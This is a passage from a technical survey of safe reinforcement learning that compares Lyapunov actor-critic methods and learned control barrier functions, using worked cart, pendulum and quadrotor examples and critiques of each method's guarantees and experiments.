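The Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), a baseline in the previous section, applies this idea to replay-buffer data. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, replace the reward with a cost c that measures distance from the goal. When the task is to bring a system to rest at a goal state of zero, c is the expected size of the next state vector. When the task is to follow a reference signal, c is the expected distance between the signal and the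 parts of the next state that should follow it.

The critic is a neural network with a vector output f(x, u), and

L(x, u) = f(x, u)ᵀ f(x, u)

A sum of squares cannot be negative. Training pulls L(x, u) towards a Bellman target, the cost of the recorded move plus the discounted value of what follows:

c + γ L_targ(x', π(x'))

L_targ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. With this target, L estimates the discounted cost of taking u now and following the current policy afterwards. Han and colleagues print the target with a maximum over the next action, which would give the cost of the worst future. The argument about the current policy's path requires the policy's own next action, and *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023), discussed below, uses that action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control* (Thorat, 2025) also describes LAC without the maximum.

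LAC then requires L to fall on average over the sampled transitions D:

average over D of [ L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) + κc ] ≤ 0

The positive constant κ sets how large the decrease must be in proportion to the cost. LAC adds the left-hand side to the policy's loss, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier λ. After each update, λ changes by a learning rate times the batch average, but never goes below zero. It rises while the constraint is violated and falls when it holds, whereas the multipliers in the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic can only rise.

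LAC trains the policy only to satisfy the stability constraint and maintain a minimum level of randomness, with no other performance term in the loss.

Han and colleagues explain that they keep the stored action u in L(x, u) because replacing it with the policy's action π(x) would let training satisfy the constraint by raising L(x, π(x)). The policy would then choose a worse action now so that the later decrease in L looks larger. A more basic reason is that x' resulted from u. Comparing the value at x' with the value of an action that wasn't taken would bring back the mismatch that the state-action certificate removes.

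Constraining the average change in L is weaker than constraining the change on each transition. Suppose a batch has two transitions, L changes by −5 on one and by +3 on the other, and κc is small enough to ignore. The average change is −1, so the constraint holds and λ falls, even though L rises on one of the transitions. If LAC set negative changes to zero before averaging, as the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic does, the average would be 1.5 and the constraint would be violated.

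Han and colleagues chose the average because their stability theorem requires only an average decrease over the states that the current policy visits. They call the batch average an unbiased estimate of that decrease, which would be true if the current policy had produced all the data. But LAC's buffer also contains data from earlier policies, so a batch can satisfy the constraint while the current policy's own transitions violate it.

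### What the condition requires of a discounted cost-to-go

When L is a discounted sum of future costs, the decrease condition can be restated as a condition on the costs themselves. Suppose the recorded move costs c, and under the current policy each later cost is ρ times the one before. As long as γρ is below 1,

L(x, u) = c + γρc + γ²ρ²c + … = c / (1 − γρ)

The sum from the next state onwards has the same form but starts at ρc:

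L(x', π(x')) = ρc / (1 − γρ) = ρ L(x, u)

L(x', π(x')) ≤ (1 − β) L(x, u) holds exactly when ρ ≤ 1 − β. With β = 0.1, the cost must shrink by at least 10 per cent per step. The discount factor cancels, so discounting cannot make a system appear to approach the goal when it stays at a fixed distance from it (ρ = 1).

Real costs rarely shrink by a constant factor. In general, L(x, u) = c + γL(x', π(x')), and substituting this into the condition gives

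L(x', π(x')) ≤ c (1 − β) / (1 − γ(1 − β))

For β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted future cost can be at most about 8.3 times the present cost, so the cost can rise temporarily. A system with costs of 1, 1.2, 0.5 and then zero satisfies the constraint at every step, although it moves away from the goal at first. A pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly also has to move away from the goal at first.

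The condition can also fail for a good policy. A stored action may leave the pendulum almost upright but moving fast. If the cost measures only the pendulum's angle, the present cost is then close to zero, and the cost of swinging past and coming back exceeds 8.3 times that amount whatever the policy does.

LAC's own condition sets the required fall in proportion to c instead of L, which makes it much looser. Under the same assumption of a constant ρ, it holds when

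ρ ≤ (1 − κ) / (1 − γκ)

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.9989, so the cost only has to shrink by about 0.1 per cent per step. This small decrease is enough because L adds up costs far into the future and can be many times larger than c.

Han and colleagues also tried an L that sums the undiscounted cost over a fixed horizon, from the present step to N steps later. Moving forward one step drops the first cost and adds a new one at the end, so the condition becomes ρ^(N+1) ≤ 1 − κ. The table gives the slowest approach each version allows when β or κ is 0.1.

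| Condition | Largest allowed ρ | Steps for the cost to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in proportion to L | 0.900 | 22 |
| LAC, sum of costs, N = 5 | 0.983 | 132 |
| LAC, sum of costs, N = 20 | 0.995 | 459 |
| LAC, discounted cost-to-go, γ = 0.99 | 0.9989 | 2,074 |

Han and colleagues trained LAC to balance a pole on a cart with the horizon N set to 5, 10, 15, 20 and infinity, where infinity means the discounted cost-to-go. The total costs at the end of training were similar, but when they hit the cart with a sudden force, policies trained with longer horizons dropped the pole more often. With the same κ, a longer horizon permits a slower recovery, which may help to explain this result. They nevertheless recommend the discounted cost-to-go for complicated systems, where they found that it generally performs better.

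*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) objects that LAC's kind of guarantee doesn't distinguish a policy that reaches the goal quickly from one that gets there eventually. Its algorithm, ALAC, uses the condition

L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) + κ [ L(x, u) − ωL(x', π(x')) ] ≤ 0

For an exact cost-to-go, L(x, u) − γL(x', π(x')) equals c, so setting ω = γ gives LAC's condition. Setting ω = 0 gives the stricter condition in the first row of the table, with κ in place of β. ALAC moves from LAC's condition towards the stricter one during training. It sets κ = 1 − λ and ω = min(λ, γ), where λ is its Lagrange multiplier, limited to between 0 and 1. As the policy learns to satisfy the constraint, λ falls and the constraint tightens. The largest allowed ρ is 0.989 at λ = 0.9 and 0.667 at λ = 0.5.

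### How LAC performed

Han and colleagues tested LAC on simulated robots and on two models of gene regulatory networks, in which the controller must make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal. They trained each algorithm ten times from random starting weights. LAC and SAC ended with similar costs on the pole-balancing task and three of the robots. SAC sometimes failed on the gene networks and converged to poorer solutions on a four-legged robot, while LAC converged in every task.

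Han and colleagues also tested stability directly on the gene networks by running trained policies from 20 random starting states. Every trajectory under LAC converged to the reference signal, while trajectories under SAC diverged or kept oscillating around it. LAC's policies also performed better when system parameters were changed, even though the comparison excluded SAC policies that had failed in training.

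In the earlier paper *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a similar policy against an adversary, a second policy that learns to choose the most harmful disturbance. The constraint uses the same difference, L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u), but lets L fall less when the disturbance is large. The resulting controller recovered from pushes four to six times as strong as its maximum control input.

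Later comparisons are less favourable to LAC. The ALAC paper tested ALAC, LAC, a version of SAC trained on costs, and several other algorithms on ten robotic tasks. The original LAC had a lower average cost than SAC on only four tasks, though a variant listed as LAC* did so on seven. ALAC had a lower average cost than LAC on all ten. On a simulated running robot, the reported costs were 1.7 for ALAC, 1.8 for LAC*, 16.6 for SAC and 119.5 for LAC. Such large differences between versions of one method suggest that performance depends heavily on the details of the constraint, not just on the stored data and the state-action critic.

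LAC also needs a cost that is zero at the goal, so it cannot use an arbitrary reward. To run LAC as a baseline, *MSACL* (2025) has to replace the reward with a quadratic function of the state. This function leaves out the control effort that the other algorithms' reward includes.

### Learning the certificate without a cost function

An algorithm can avoid designing a cost by training a network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions directly. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, do this with a function of the state alone. Their method, POLYC, estimates how fast L changes from two consecutive states:

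[ L(x') − L(x) ] / Δt

where Δt is the time between them. The training loss penalises negative values of L, positive rates of change and a non-zero value at the goal.

This loss does not use the reward, so POLYC can pursue stability and reward separately. Chang and Gao trained two simulated walking robots to run as fast as possible while a Lyapunov function encouraged them to hold their joints in an upright posture. LAC did not work on these tasks because its cost function can only express settling at a goal.

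POLYC needs fresh data because the rate of change depends on the action that led from x to x', and L(x) has no input for that action. With old data, POLYC would penalize a policy for the cart's stored move even if that policy would have moved the other way. Chang and Gao describe their method as inherently on-policy and not very sample-efficient. They suggest that importance sampling, which reweights old data by how likely the current policy is to choose the same actions, might allow off-policy learning, but they leave this open.

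Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by combining POLYC's loss with LAC's state-action input. They define the rate of change for a stored transition as

ΔL = [ L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) ] / Δt

and train L to minimise

average over D of { max[0, −L(x, u)] + max[0, ΔL + μ] } + L(x_G, π(x_G))²

where x_G is the goal. The first term penalises negative values, the second penalises any transition on which L falls more slowly than the rate μ, and the last pulls L to zero at the goal. The maximum comes before the average, so in the example with changes of −5 and +3 the fall would not cancel the rise.

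The minimum rate μ, which Gill and Constantiescu set by hand, controls how steep L is and so how strongly it influences the policy. A positive μ also rules out a network that outputs zero everywhere, which gives no information about stability, by penalising it by μ on every transition. That network would have zero loss if μ were zero.

But if μ is positive, the loss cannot reach zero at the goal. If the policy holds the system there, x' = x_G and the action stays the same, so ΔL is zero and the second term equals μ. The same problem occurs near the goal. Suppose μ = 1 and Δt = 0.1, so L must fall by at least 0.1 per step. A pair with L = 0.5 can meet this requirement for at most five steps. Any pair with L below 0.1 fails immediately, because L would have to become negative on the next step. The condition L(x', π(x')) ≤ (1 − β) L(x, u) avoids this problem because the required decrease shrinks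 with L.

Gill and Constantiescu propose training with a positive μ and then checking stability with μ set to zero. The zero function would also pass this check, so one must also confirm that L is positive away from the goal. They also treat the loss with positive μ converging to zero as a sign that the algorithm has found a Lyapunov function. But that loss can converge to zero only if the sample has no states close to the goal, and a stable system should spend most of its time there.

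They add the certificate to two standard algorithms. The Lyapunov soft actor-critic (LSAC) trains L on batches from the replay buffer and adds a penalty to SAC's usual policy loss:

w · max[0, ΔL + μ]

The weight w is fixed by hand, so there is no multiplier to adjust. When L falls fast enough, the penalty is zero and the policy is optimized for reward alone. As in LAC, the gradient passes through π(x'), so the penalty changes the action the policy would take at the stored next state.

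Lyapunov proximal policy optimization (LPPO) builds on PPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO's advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average at that state. LPPO subtracts the same penalty from it, which makes the policy less likely to repeat actions after which L falls too slowly. LPPO trains L only on transitions from the latest policy.

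### The pendulum and the quadrotor

Gill and Constantiescu tested LSAC on a standard simulated pendulum that sometimes has to swing back and forth before it can get upright. They compared LSAC with SAC, PPO, LAC and POLYC over the first 100,000 training steps, with ten random seeds. LSAC reached the highest reward and needed the fewest steps to get there.

In a sample run after training, LSAC held the pendulum closest to upright, with little noise. POLYC also came close but was noisier, while SAC and LAC were steady but settled further away. Gill and Constantiescu also marked the states along simulated trajectories where each learned Lyapunov function rose, and found far fewer for LSAC than for POLYC or LAC. This is unsurprising for LAC, whose constraint allows L to rise at some states as long as the average falls.

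LSAC and SAC differ only in the Lyapunov penalty, so comparing them suggests that the penalty speeds up learning on this task. However, Gill and Constantiescu tuned μ and w by hand and did not report how sensitive the results are to them. A pendulum's state also consists of only an angle and a speed, so a buffer of 100,000 transitions can cover the possible states densely, which is much harder for a robot with many joints.

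The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that had to follow a recorded flight path. Its state has 13 components, covering errors in position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, and the controller sets the total thrust and three rotation rates. Gill and Constantiescu say they used only on-policy algorithms here because Chang and Gao had shown that SAC and LAC could not learn a useful quadrotor controller. But Chang and Gao report this failure only for LAC in their discussion of the quadrotor.

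Over ten seeds, LPPO and POLYC reached similar rewards, slightly above PPO's, and LPPO converged faster than POLYC. In the sample flights, LPPO followed the path most accurately. POLYC stayed close to LPPO's accuracy until the end, while PPO had larger errors throughout.

In these quadrotor results, the state-action loss works at least as well as POLYC's when the data are fresh. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because LPPO also has the minimum rate μ and combines the penalty with the advantage differently. LPPO never uses old data, so the evidence for learning this certificate from a replay buffer comes only from the pendulum.

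Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that their algorithms have no theoretical guarantee yet and that they have not measured the bias introduced by data from earlier policies. This bias comes from the mix of states and actions in the buffer, which determines where the certificate is accurate. Like Chang and Gao, they suggest importance sampling as a possible remedy.

### Checking the critic during operation

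LAC and LSAC train the policy to satisfy a decrease condition but do not check the condition when the policy runs. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) checks it at every step. The CALF agent learns a Q-function of future cost and needs a second controller already known to bring the system to the goal.

After each move, CALF tries to update the critic so that it fits recent data and meets two constraints. The critic's value at the current state and action must be lower than at the last accepted pair by at least a fixed amount ν. This value must also lie between two multiples of the squared distance from the origin, which prevents the critic from meeting the first constraint with arbitrary values. If some update meets both constraints, the agent accepts it and continues using the critic to choose actions. Otherwise, it keeps the old critic and lets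 the known controller act.

Osinenko and colleagues prove that if the known controller brings the system to the goal, CALF does too. The proof depends on the fixed decrease ν, which limits the number of successful steps just as μ does in LSAC's loss. If the critic's value starts at 10 and ν is 0.1, their bound allows 99 accepted updates after the start. Once the critic can no longer meet the constraints, the known controller acts alone and takes the system to the goal. The guarantee therefore holds even if the critic learns badly.

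In a simulation, CALF controlled a wheeled robot that had to reach a target 1.4 metres away, with a patch of ground on the way that slowed it to 1 centimetre per second. CALF reached the target with all 25 random seeds. The same learning algorithm without the constraints or the known controller never did, and a modified version of that algorithm succeeded only in some runs. CALF also achieved a lower cost than the known controller alone. It learned to go around the slow patch, which the known controller did not take into account.

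Osinenko and colleagues call CALF model-free because it uses no model, given or learned, to compute the critic's actions. But the known controller must still be supplied separately. In this experiment, they used a feedback law from earlier work on wheeled robots, and that law relies on the geometry of how such robots move.

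## How can a safety barrier be learned from stored transitions?

To train a Lyapunov function, an algorithm can compute the distance to the goal at every stored state. Safety data are less informative because the mistake that made a robot's collision unavoidable may have occurred many steps earlier, in records that show no collision. To learn a barrier, an algorithm has to carry information about collisions back to the states that led to them.

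### States that look safe but are already lost

Suppose the earlier cart, whose action is an acceleration, has a limit of 2 m/s² in either direction and the wall is at 1 metre. Stopping from 1 m/s takes 0.3 metres, so the cart has to start braking by 0.7 metres. If it is still moving at 1 m/s at 0.8 metres, full braking takes it to 0.90, 0.98 and then 1.04 metres, so it can't avoid hitting the wall. The distance to the wall isn't a valid barrier because it is positive at 0.8 metres, even though a crash is already unavoidable.

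Zhao, Miao and colleagues define irrecoverable states in NLBAC, the successor to the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic. A state is irrecoverable if no violation has happened yet but every policy has a positive probability of causing one later. The unsafe set contains these states and the violations themselves. Where the set begins depends on the cart's speed and brakes, which a collision label doesn't include.

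### A value function for violations

Value functions already carry information backwards in time, and Zhao and colleagues use one as a barrier. They define a signal b(x) that is 0 at ordinary states and a negative constant D at violations, and add up its discounted future values under the current policy π:

H_π(x) = E[ b(x₀) + γb(x₁) + γ²b(x₂) + … ]

The result is a certificate for one policy. A state counts as safe under π if π has zero probability of ever causing a violation from there, and as unsafe otherwise, even if a better policy could save it. To be a barrier certificate of π, a function must be non-negative on π's safe set, negative everywhere else, and satisfy

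H_π(x') ≥ (1 − ε) H_π(x)

at every safe state, where x' is the next state under π.

Their lemma shows that the discounted sum meets all three requirements. From a safe state, every future signal is 0, so H_π is 0 there and at the next state. From any other state, a future violation has positive probability and no term in the sum is positive, so H_π is negative. The lemma also assumes a number N such that every trajectory from a doomed state reaches a violation within N steps.

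For a fixed policy, Zhao and colleagues prove that repeated Bellman updates converge to H_π. Each update replaces H(x) with b(x) plus γ times the expected H at the next state, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 230 exact updates cut the error to a tenth. Nobody has to design a barrier function, and the only labels needed are the violations.

This certificate can be trained without a model, but H takes only the state as input, so checking the current action requires a model to predict the next state. NLBAC makes this prediction with a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that learns the system's rate of change from data. If the training transitions come from a replay buffer, H also has the same mismatch described for the Lyapunov network of the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic.

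### How faint the warning can be

The bound N matters in practice because it limits how close to zero a doomed state's value can be. For a deterministic policy and system, a violation n steps ahead contributes γⁿD to a state's value. With γ = 0.99 and n = 200, γⁿ is about 0.134, so if D = −20, a state 200 steps before a single violation has a value of about −2.7, while a safe state has a value of 0. A network could tell the two apart if its errors stay below about 1.3.

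With D = −0.1, the same state has a value of about −0.013, and an error of 0.007 is enough to confuse the two. A D of larger magnitude helps only against errors that do not grow with it. The value at the violation is D or lower, so the range of outputs the network must fit grows in proportion to the warning.

The certificate H is also flat across the whole safe set. An exact H stays at 0 until the policy is going to crash, so it has no slope to guide the policy away from the set's edge. Any slope inside the set comes from the network's smoothing or its errors. The distance to a wall, by contrast, shrinks as the cart approaches, which gives the policy an early signal.

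### How the safe set grows

A certificate for one policy would be of limited use if that policy were poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore alternate between evaluating the policy and improving it. Given the current policy π_n, the next one maximises the expected reward value at the next state, subject to

H_n(x') ≥ (1 − ε) H_n(x) at every state x

where H_n is the certificate of π_n and x' now follows the new policy.

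Their theorem says that the safe set of each new policy contains that of the one before, and that these sets converge to the full set of states that any policy could keep safe. The expected reward from states that are already safe never falls. The proof needs the following conditions:

- The first policy has a safe set that is not empty.
- Rewards are bounded, and ε is at least 1.
- At any state where some policy satisfies the constraint, the optimiser finds one. Elsewhere it picks the policy whose next state has the highest H_n.

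The safe set cannot shrink under the new policy. At any state that is safe under π_n, H_n is 0, so the constraint requires H_n to be at least 0 at the next state, which is therefore also safe under π_n. The same argument applies at every later step, so the new policy never causes a violation from such a state.

The safe set grows by adding states just outside it. Suppose π_n accelerates at 0.6 metres and 1 m/s and crashes, but would brake correctly from 0.7 metres and 0.8 m/s. Braking at the first state leads to the second, where H_n is 0. The updated policy must therefore brake at the first state, or take another action that leads into the old safe set, so the first state becomes safe.

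A rate ε above 1 breaks the induction for a hand-written barrier, but not here, because H_n is exactly 0 on the safe set and so (1 − ε)H_n is also 0. At an unsafe state, a rate below 1 would allow an action that only makes H_n less negative, while ε = 1 requires an action that leads directly into the safe set whenever one exists.

Policy iteration also explains the theorem. Under these conditions, the update always picks an action that leads to the highest available H_n, so it is a form of policy iteration with b as the reward. In a system with finitely many states and actions, policy iteration reaches the best achievable value at every state, and that value is 0 exactly at the states that some policy can keep safe.

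Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods search only near the current policy, so the researchers expect in practice to find a locally optimal solution whose safe set is a subset of the full safe set. The argument also assumes that H_n is exact. If the network gives a doomed state a value of 0, the constraint allows the new policy to enter that state, and the safe set can shrink.

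### Can SAC's policy be safe with probability one?

NLBAC builds on SAC, whose random policy gives every action within the limits a positive probability density. This conflicts with a definition of safety that requires zero probability of a violation. The argument below is an inference from the definitions, not a result from Zhao and colleagues.

The velocity-controlled cart is at 0.5 metres, with a top speed of 1 m/s and the wall at 1 metre. Six actions in a row above 0.9 m/s would take it past the wall. If a well-trained policy has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing such an action at each step, the chance of six in a row is 1 in a trillion. Because this chance is above zero, the cart's position is outside the policy's safe set.

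The same holds for every state from which some range of action sequences would cause a violation. In most tasks that includes every state, so the safe set is empty. The theorem then has no safe state to start from, and training cannot create one while the policy keeps its full range of actions. If the chance of crashing within some fixed number of steps never falls below a positive minimum, a run with no time limit is certain to crash eventually.

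A learned certificate will not detect a risk of 1 in a trillion, and for many purposes it doesn't need to. H divided by D is the expected discounted number of future violations, so with D = −20, H = −0.2 means an expected 0.01 violations. Requiring H to be zero therefore applies the total-cost constraint from the first section at each state separately, with a limit of zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same construction for a baseline called feasible actor-critic, setting the limit on discounted cost to zero to obtain a hard constraint.

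Another option is to run the policy without noise, always taking the action tanh(μ(x)), because a deterministic policy can have a non-empty safe set. H would then have to describe the deterministic policy, but SAC collects its data with the noisy one, which may crash from states where the deterministic one would not.

### Fitting the barrier conditions to the policy's own data

An algorithm can also train a network to satisfy the barrier conditions directly, as POLYC does with the Lyapunov conditions. In *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* (2023), Yang, Jiang and colleagues train a certificate by minimising its violations of the barrier conditions on recorded transitions.

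They extend the usual one-step condition to several steps. Applying the one-step condition n times, as in the earlier induction, gives a condition of this kind:

h(x_{t+n}) ≥ (1 − η)ⁿ h(x_t)

The extra steps help with doomed states. A cart braking from 1 m/s at 0.8 metres reaches 0.90 metres after one step, and that state has no collision label. A one-step loss can therefore train the network to score the starting state as unsafe only if the network already scores the state at 0.90 metres correctly. After three steps the cart is at 1.04 metres, past the wall, so a three-step loss connects the doomed starting state directly to a labelled violation.

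Looking further ahead increases variance, because what happens over many steps depends more on chance and on the particular actions taken. Yang and colleagues describe their multi-step loss as a balance between this variance and the bias that comes from relying on the network's own estimates.

To improve the policy without a model, they put an importance-sampling weight in the constraint. For a recorded action u, the usual weight is

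w = π_new(u | x) / π_old(u | x)

Suppose a recorded action produced a residual of 0.03. The weighted residual is 0.03w, and the new policy can reduce it by making that action less likely. The algorithm can do this without computing how h(x') would change with the action. But it learns only whether the recorded action was bad, so it must find a better one by sampling.

Yang and colleagues say that the policy being trained collects the transitions, which suggests that training is on-policy and that the weight corrects for changes to the policy since collection. The same correction would work poorly on an old replay buffer because a few transitions would dominate the constraint. A weight covering several steps is a product of ratios, so over ten steps it is about 58 if each ratio is 1.5 and about 0.001 if each is 0.5.

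Yang and colleagues tested the method on classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance in the Safety Gym benchmark, and the driving simulator MetaDrive. They report near-zero violations and high performance compared with the baselines, and say that on multiple tasks the learned certificates correctly identified the regions from which the system could stay safe.

### Checking an action before taking it

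A barrier that takes the action as input can reject a dangerous action without predicting where it leads. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, define such a function Q_B(x, u) together with a set S of safe states. With their signs reversed, so that positive values mean safe, the definition has three parts:

1. S is not empty, and every state in it satisfies the safety constraint.
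2. Every state in S has at least one action with Q_B(x, u) ≥ 0.
3. From any state in S, every action with Q_B(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to another state in S.

The controller then picks the best-performing action among those with Q_B(x, u) ≥ 0. Part 2 ensures that such an action exists, and part 3 keeps the next state in S, so a system that starts in S stays there.

The largest safe set comes from a function that records the worst safety margin on the best possible future path:

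Q_B(x, u) = min{ h(x), max over u' of Q_B(x', u') }

Here h is only the distance to the wall, and the recursion identifies the states from which the cart cannot stop in time. If the cart starts at 0.6 metres, moving at 1 m/s, and brakes fully, it stops at 0.90 metres, with a smallest margin of 0.10 metres. If it coasts for one step and then brakes, it stops exactly at the wall, with a margin of 0. If it accelerates for one step at 2 m/s² and then brakes, it reaches 1.12 metres, a margin of −0.12 metres. The cart's position after the first step is 0.7 metres in all three cases, so the distance barrier could not distinguish them.

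The discounted sum H gives less weight to a violation far in the future than to an immediate one. The worst margin does not depend on when the violation occurs. It is also positive, rather than zero, well inside the safe set, so the policy gets a graded signal before a violation occurs.

Training uses transitions (x, u, x') and needs no model. The loss is

sum over D of { [ min(h(x), max over u' of Q_B(x', u')) − Q_B(x, u) ]² − ρ Q_B(x, u) }

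where ρ is a small positive weight. Old transitions remain valid, as they do for a state-action Lyapunov function. He and colleagues do not require them to come from a replay buffer, and suggest random or grid-based sampling from a simulator or an experiment.

The recursion has more than one solution, and the last term pushes the network towards the largest. If h never falls below −5, for example, the constant −5 is a solution, but it would classify every action as unsafe. He and colleagues prove that any exact solution that is non-negative for at least one state and action is a valid state-action barrier, and that the largest solution has the largest safe set.

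It can also raise the learned values too much. If training holds the target fixed during each update, as Q-learning usually does, the best fit is the target plus ρ/2, and this excess accumulates as values pass back along a path. Full braking from 0.8 metres and 1 m/s has a true value of −0.10, because the cart stops at 1.10 metres. With ρ = 0.04, each of the six states on this path adds 0.02, so the learned value becomes +0.02. The filter would then accept full braking, even though no action from this state can keep the cart safe.

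He and colleagues give no formal guarantee for this version because the learning error could in principle become unbounded. The recursion lacks the discount factor that makes ordinary value learning converge. They suggest adding one, and report that both the discounted and undiscounted versions were numerically stable in their case study. They also train the barrier using an expert controller already known to be safe, and prove that this version is safe if the learning errors are bounded. In vehicle simulations, their framework satisfied the constraints and completed the task better than model-based methods and reward shaping.

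### Predicting failure over a fixed horizon

A legged robot may stumble for several steps before it falls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels each recorded state by whether the robot went the next H steps without a terminal failure. A network learns to predict this label, and extra losses encourage its output to change smoothly and to satisfy a barrier condition between steps.

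The policy learns with PPO, which is on-policy, but the safety critic learns off-policy from a replay buffer. The buffer has a safe and an unsafe part, and a fixed share of every batch comes from each. This is because falls become rare as the policy improves, and a critic trained mostly on recent successes could lose the ability to recognize them.

Fixed shares also change what the critic's output means. Suppose 1 per cent of states lead to a fall, but half of each batch comes from the unsafe buffer. A state with a true 1 per cent chance of a fall then appears equally often with either label, and the critic learns to predict 50 per cent. The output can still rank states by danger, but it no longer gives the probability of a fall during operation.

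Unlike single transitions, the labels can go out of date, because whether the robot fell within the next 25 steps depends on the policy it was following. A later policy may easily handle a state from which a clumsy early one fell, but the unsafe buffer keeps the old label, which should make the critic too cautious about some states. A "safe" label from an earlier policy can make the critic too lenient if the new policy behaves more riskily in that state.

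The critic comes in two versions. The first takes only the state, and obtains the effect of an action from the equations of the simulator. The second, q, takes the action too, and needs no model in operation. Its constraint on a candidate action u has the form of a barrier condition:

q(x_t, u) − m ≥ (1 − η) [ q(x_{t−1}, u_{t−1}) − m ]

where m is a safety margin. If the policy's action fails, a filter moves it in the direction that raises q fastest. Ju and colleagues found the second version less sensitive to errors in the simulator's model, and say that it generalises better to changed conditions.

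Several critics, trained from different starting weights, indicate how uncertain the prediction is. The algorithm averages the more pessimistic ones to get a cautious estimate of safety. It also uses their disagreement σ to set the strength of the correction. With a the slope of the critic with respect to the action and s the shortfall in the constraint, the correction is

s a / ( |a|² + σ²/λ )

A larger σ makes the correction smaller. With a = 1, λ = 1 and s = 0.3, the correction is 0.3 when the critics agree (σ = 0) and 0.15 when σ = 1. Ju and colleagues intend this to relax the constraint where the critics are unreliable. But unfamiliar states are often dangerous, and the filter makes smaller corrections there to actions it has classified as unsafe.

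The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot, on flat and uneven ground, with either random errors added to its actions or pushes to its body. PPO alone failed quickly as action errors became frequent. Adding a conventional neural barrier helped, and the new critic gave the highest success rates in all four settings. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which tended to lower both reward and success.

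### Learning from a fixed data set

If a learned barrier rates an unsafe action as safe, the policy may try it and add the result to the replay buffer, which helps correct the barrier. With a fixed data set, there is no such correction, so the maximum over next actions in the state-action barrier becomes a weakness because it selects untested actions that the network overrates.

V-OCBF avoids untested actions by removing the action from the barrier. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, start from a similar recursion for the worst margin, but apply it only to recorded transitions. Their training target is

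(1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), B(x') }

where B is the barrier network, h is a function that is negative at violations, and x' is the recorded next state. The discount factor γ, close to 1, rules out the constant solutions that satisfy the undiscounted recursion.

Ordinary least squares would fit the average of these targets over the actions in the data, good and bad. Suppose the data contain two transitions from 0.6 metres and 1 m/s, one where the cart braked and one where it accelerated, with targets of 0.10 and −0.12. Their average is −0.01, so the learned barrier would classify the state as unsafe even though braking keeps the cart safe.

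Expectile regression weights the two kinds of error differently. With y the target minus the prediction, the loss is

τ y² if y ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) y² if y < 0

At τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 the prediction approaches the highest target in the data. At τ = 0.9, the two targets give a value of 0.078, so the state counts as safe. The barrier is learned from the better action without evaluating any action outside the data.

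But this works only if the targets differ because the actions differ. On a slippery floor, the same braking action might give 0.10 half the time and −0.12 the other half. The expectile is again 0.078, although the cart crashes in half the cases. A barrier without an action input can't distinguish the effect of a good action from luck. Tayal and colleagues argue for favouring the best observed outcomes when the dynamics are deterministic, and use an expectile instead of the maximum to limit the effect of lucky transitions.

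Because the barrier B leaves out the action, V-OCBF still needs a dynamics model to filter actions in operation. It filters them by solving a quadratic program that depends on how B changes with the action, which it estimates using a dynamics network trained on the same data. The program may consider actions that the data set lacks, so the model has to extrapolate instead of the barrier. This may be easier for the model because it assumes that an action's effect is linear at each state. For a single control, two different actions near the same state are therefore enough to estimate the effect.

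Tayal and colleagues tested this division of labour on a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. With the learned model in the filter, 98.28 per cent of episodes were safe, compared with 99.52 per cent with the true dynamics. Errors in the model may account for most of the failures with the learned model, since using the true dynamics reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 1.72 to 0.48 per cent, though the researchers call the results close. Using the learned model to train the barrier as well lowered the safe share to 94.64 per cent.

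### Distrusting unfamiliar states

A different remedy is to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains a barrier B on states labelled safe or unsafe. The loss trains B to be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, to satisfy the barrier condition on recorded transitions to safe states and violate it on transitions to unsafe ones, and to be smooth.

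They then add a term modelled on conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. At each safe state, the algorithm draws random actions, predicts the next states with a learned model, and lowers a soft maximum of the barrier's values there:

τ ln Σ exp( B(x̂'_v) / τ )

v ranges over the sampled actions, and τ is a temperature, unrelated to the τ of the expectile. The term lowers the highest value most strongly. With τ = 0.1 and two predicted states valued at 0.5 and 0.1, about 98 per cent of the term's gradient falls on the first. The term can also lower the values of familiar safe states, but the rest of the loss counteracts this. Nothing counteracts it at unfamiliar states, so their values fall and the filter learns to avoid them.

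Conservative Q-learning also raises the value of recorded actions. Tabbara and Sibai block the gradient that would do this, so the new term only lowers values and the recorded states keep the values that the barrier conditions give them. Without this change, the learned barriers generally performed worse.

This method needs a model for training as well as for filtering, and the model is least reliable for actions missing from the data. If it wrongly predicts that an untested action leads to a familiar state, the penalty applies to the wrong state. The labels are also a problem if the labeller marks only collisions as unsafe, because the cart at 0.8 metres and 1 m/s then counts as safe and the loss raises its value. Only the conditions on recorded moves can lower that value again, whereas V-OCBF's recursion explicitly passes the collision back to that state.

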